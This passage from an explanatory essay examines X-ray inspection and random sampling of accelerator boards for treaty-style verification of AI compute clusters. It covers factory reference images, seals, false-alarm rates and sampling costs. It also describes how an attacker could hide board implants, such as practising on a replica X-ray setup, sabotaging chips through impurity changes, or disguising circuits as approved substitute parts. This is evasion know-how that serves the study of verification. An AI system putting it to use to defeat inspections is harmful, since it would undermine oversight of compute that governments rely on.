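In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A single inspection after installation would cost about 1% as much as the hardware, and yearly inspections would reach 5% over the cluster's life. Cankaya also wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, but each inspection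 under this plan would take 200,000 hours of manual work.

### What a factory image can prove

Imaging at the factory is cheaper and gives clearer pictures, because the cold plates are not yet in the way. A factory that already X-rays every board in 3D would mainly have to keep the images. If a five-minute scan covers 115 fields, with 32 views per field and 6.7 million two-byte pixels per view, the raw images take up about 49 gigabytes per board, or 2.5 petabytes for the cluster. That is a modest amount of storage for a company that runs 100,000 accelerators.

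A factory image shows the board only as it was on the day it was imaged. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) points out that an attacker can solder new parts onto a circuit board after manufacture, whereas adding a circuit to a finished chip is considered infeasible. The image therefore needs to be combined with a seal or constant surveillance, as in Apple's process.

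Seals are practical at this scale. The cluster has 25,000 trays, and Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020. However, Cankaya doubts that any seal will give full assurance against a highly capable government in the near future, and therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards also watch the hardware.

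Trusting a factory image also means trusting whoever runs the machine. A government that distrusts the manufacturer would need its own staff or its own machine in the factory. Imaging after installation avoids part of this problem because inspectors can bring their own equipment, but they still need a reliable reference to compare the new images with.

The two approaches work best together. If the factory images every board, inspectors can later remove a few and compare each with its own earlier image. The board should still have the same parts and even the same voids in its solder, so this comparison avoids most of the harmless differences between boards. Legitimate repairs would still show, so the owner would need records of them. Each scan also adds to the board's X-ray dose, and two scans of 15 milligray each would bring it to the strict limit of 30 milligray that ViTrox cites.

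### Looking for alterations instead of defects

An ordinary AXI program measures only the joints in the board's design file, so it doesn't measure a part that somebody has added. The board passes unless the added part darkens the image of a joint that the program checks.

To find additions, the software has to compare the whole image with a reference image. Resolution is not the main difficulty, since a part 3 mm across covers 300 pixels in each direction at 10 µm. But many kinds of alteration barely change the image:

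| Alteration | Would solder limits catch it? | Would a reference image reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra part in an open area | No | Yes, and so would a photograph |
| Extra part beneath a package or heat sink | Only if it disturbs a joint | Usually, if enough X-rays get through |
| Added or cut copper track | No | Sometimes, with a fine 3D scan |
| Different chip in an identical package | No | Only if its size or connections differ |
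| Changed firmware | No | No |

Chips are the biggest gap in X-ray inspection. Silicon absorbs X-rays about as weakly as aluminium, so a chip 0.8 mm thick blocks only about 4% of the beam at 80 keV. Its circuits are also thousands of times finer than a 10 µm pixel. Even destructive methods can miss sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore treats every chip made by the other side as untrusted, even after inspection, and would monitor the data going in and out of the servers instead. Some parts of that monitoring system, such as fibre splitters, should contain no electronics. X-rays may be more useful for confirming that than for examining accelerators.

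A reference comparison also finds many differences that do not matter, because manufacturers buy the same capacitor from several suppliers, revise their designs and repair boards by hand. Suppose each board has 3,000 parts and 0.1% of them look different from the reference. That is three differences per board and 150,000 across the cluster, which would take 5,000 hours to review at two minutes each.

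Grouping identical differences would sharply reduce the number that inspectors have to review. If 10,000 boards have the same substitute capacitor in the same position, inspectors can examine a few and approve the rest together. But an attacker who knows which substitutes are acceptable can make an added circuit look like one of them.

The reference itself may be compromised. If somebody altered the design or every board in the production run, all the boards will match and the comparison will find no differences. Inspectors would need an independent reference, such as a trusted design file or a board that their own laboratory has taken apart.

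Factory error rates don't predict how often inspectors would miss a deliberate alteration, because they measure accidental defects and an attacker can choose an alteration that is hard to see. Cankaya warns that attackers can practise in secret on a replica of the verification setup. With the same model of X-ray machine, they could keep changing an implant or moving it into heavier shadow until it no longer stood out.

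*A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) calls X-ray imaging a powerful tool for finding security problems in circuit boards. To learn how often it works on accelerator boards, a separate team would have to hide parts on some of them, and inspectors would count how many they found. The 2020 benchmarking paper provides a tool for this kind of test. It inserts many different alterations into ten open-source board designs, and it was built because researchers tend to validate detection methods on examples they made themselves.

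Human reviewers may also miss an altered joint, because people often miss rare targets. In this cluster, a single altered joint would appear among 500,000 false calls.

False alarms also do more harm here than in a factory, where the worst outcome is usually an unnecessary repair. In a treaty inspection, a false alarm could lead to an accusation against a government. To average less than one wrong accusation across 50,000 boards, the whole process, including review, must wrongly condemn fewer than 20 boards in a million. With 20,000 joints per board, that means wrongly condemning fewer than one joint in a billion. Cankaya argues that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical anomaly as cheating, and wants both sides to agree in advance on how they will investigate anomalies.

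Electrical tests might find some added parts without imaging. *PDNPulse* (2022) measures how a board's power wiring responds to signals of different frequencies. On one test board, an extra microcontroller changed the response noticeably above 100 MHz, and an added resistor could be detected too. But both board designs tested had only two layers. An accelerator board has far more copper and many more capacitors, which could mask the effect of one small part.

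### How many boards to sample

Inspectors can avoid most of the cost by examining a random sample. If a fraction f of the boards is altered and they examine n boards, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered board is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of the boards altered, the chance reaches 95% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

So about 300 boards are enough, and the number would be nearly the same for a cluster ten times as large. Sampling works poorly when only a few boards are altered. The chance of picking one particular board out of 50,000 equals the share of boards examined, so a 95% chance of including a single altered board requires imaging 47,500 boards.

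Including an altered board is useful only if the inspectors recognise the alteration. If they do so with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula, and the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/d. The table gives the number of boards needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered board among 50,000:

| Altered boards | Inspectors recognise all | Recognise 90% | Recognise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
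| 5,000 (10%) | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 500 (1%) | 300 | 330 | 600 |
| 50 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 5,800 |
| 10 | 12,900 | 14,400 | 25,900 |
| 5 | 22,500 | 25,000 | 45,100 |
| 1 | 47,500 | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because even imaging every board finds the altered one only 90% or 50% of the time. Repeating the scan on the same machine would not help much, since an implant that looks normal in one scan will probably look normal in the next.

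The chance of recognising an alteration is also the number inspectors know least about. Suppose they examine 300 boards and find nothing. If 1% of the boards were altered, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one if they recognise every alteration, 78% if they recognise half, and 26% if they recognise a tenth.

Inspectors can probably catch a large violation by examining a small share of the world's chips. Baker assumes that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and sets the world's supply at a deliberately high 2.5 billion. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. With that number, Baker's formula gives about 460 to 4,650 chips a year. If each came from a different board, a worldwide programme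 would examine fewer than a tenth as many boards as this one cluster contains. These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip and can choose their sample from a list of all the chips.

Sampling 300 installed boards would take 25 hours of imaging and 1,200 hours of technicians' time. The labour would cost $90,000, and three ruined boards would cost another $180,000. Baker's assumption of 100 idle chips per examination is reasonable here because the boards would come from racks all over the cluster. Under that assumption, the lost computing time would cost about $820,000. The total of roughly $1.1 million is 0.02% of the cluster's price.

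The sample has to be random, and the operator must not be able to swap boards after learning which ones the inspectors want. Baker recommends short notice, random timing and video surveillance. Labels can be copied, as in the alleged smuggling scheme, which is a good reason to check each chip's electronic identity too.

Sampling offers almost no protection against an attacker who needs only one board, for instance to copy the data that passes through it, because a sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including that board. Apple limits the harm one compromised server can do. A user's device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and the system hides the user's identity from the equipment that chooses among those servers. An attacker who controls one server can therefore read only a small portion of the requests and cannot steer a particular person's data to it. This works because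 Apple's servers handle separate requests from many people. It would be harder in a cluster where thousands of boards train one model together and continually exchange parts of it.
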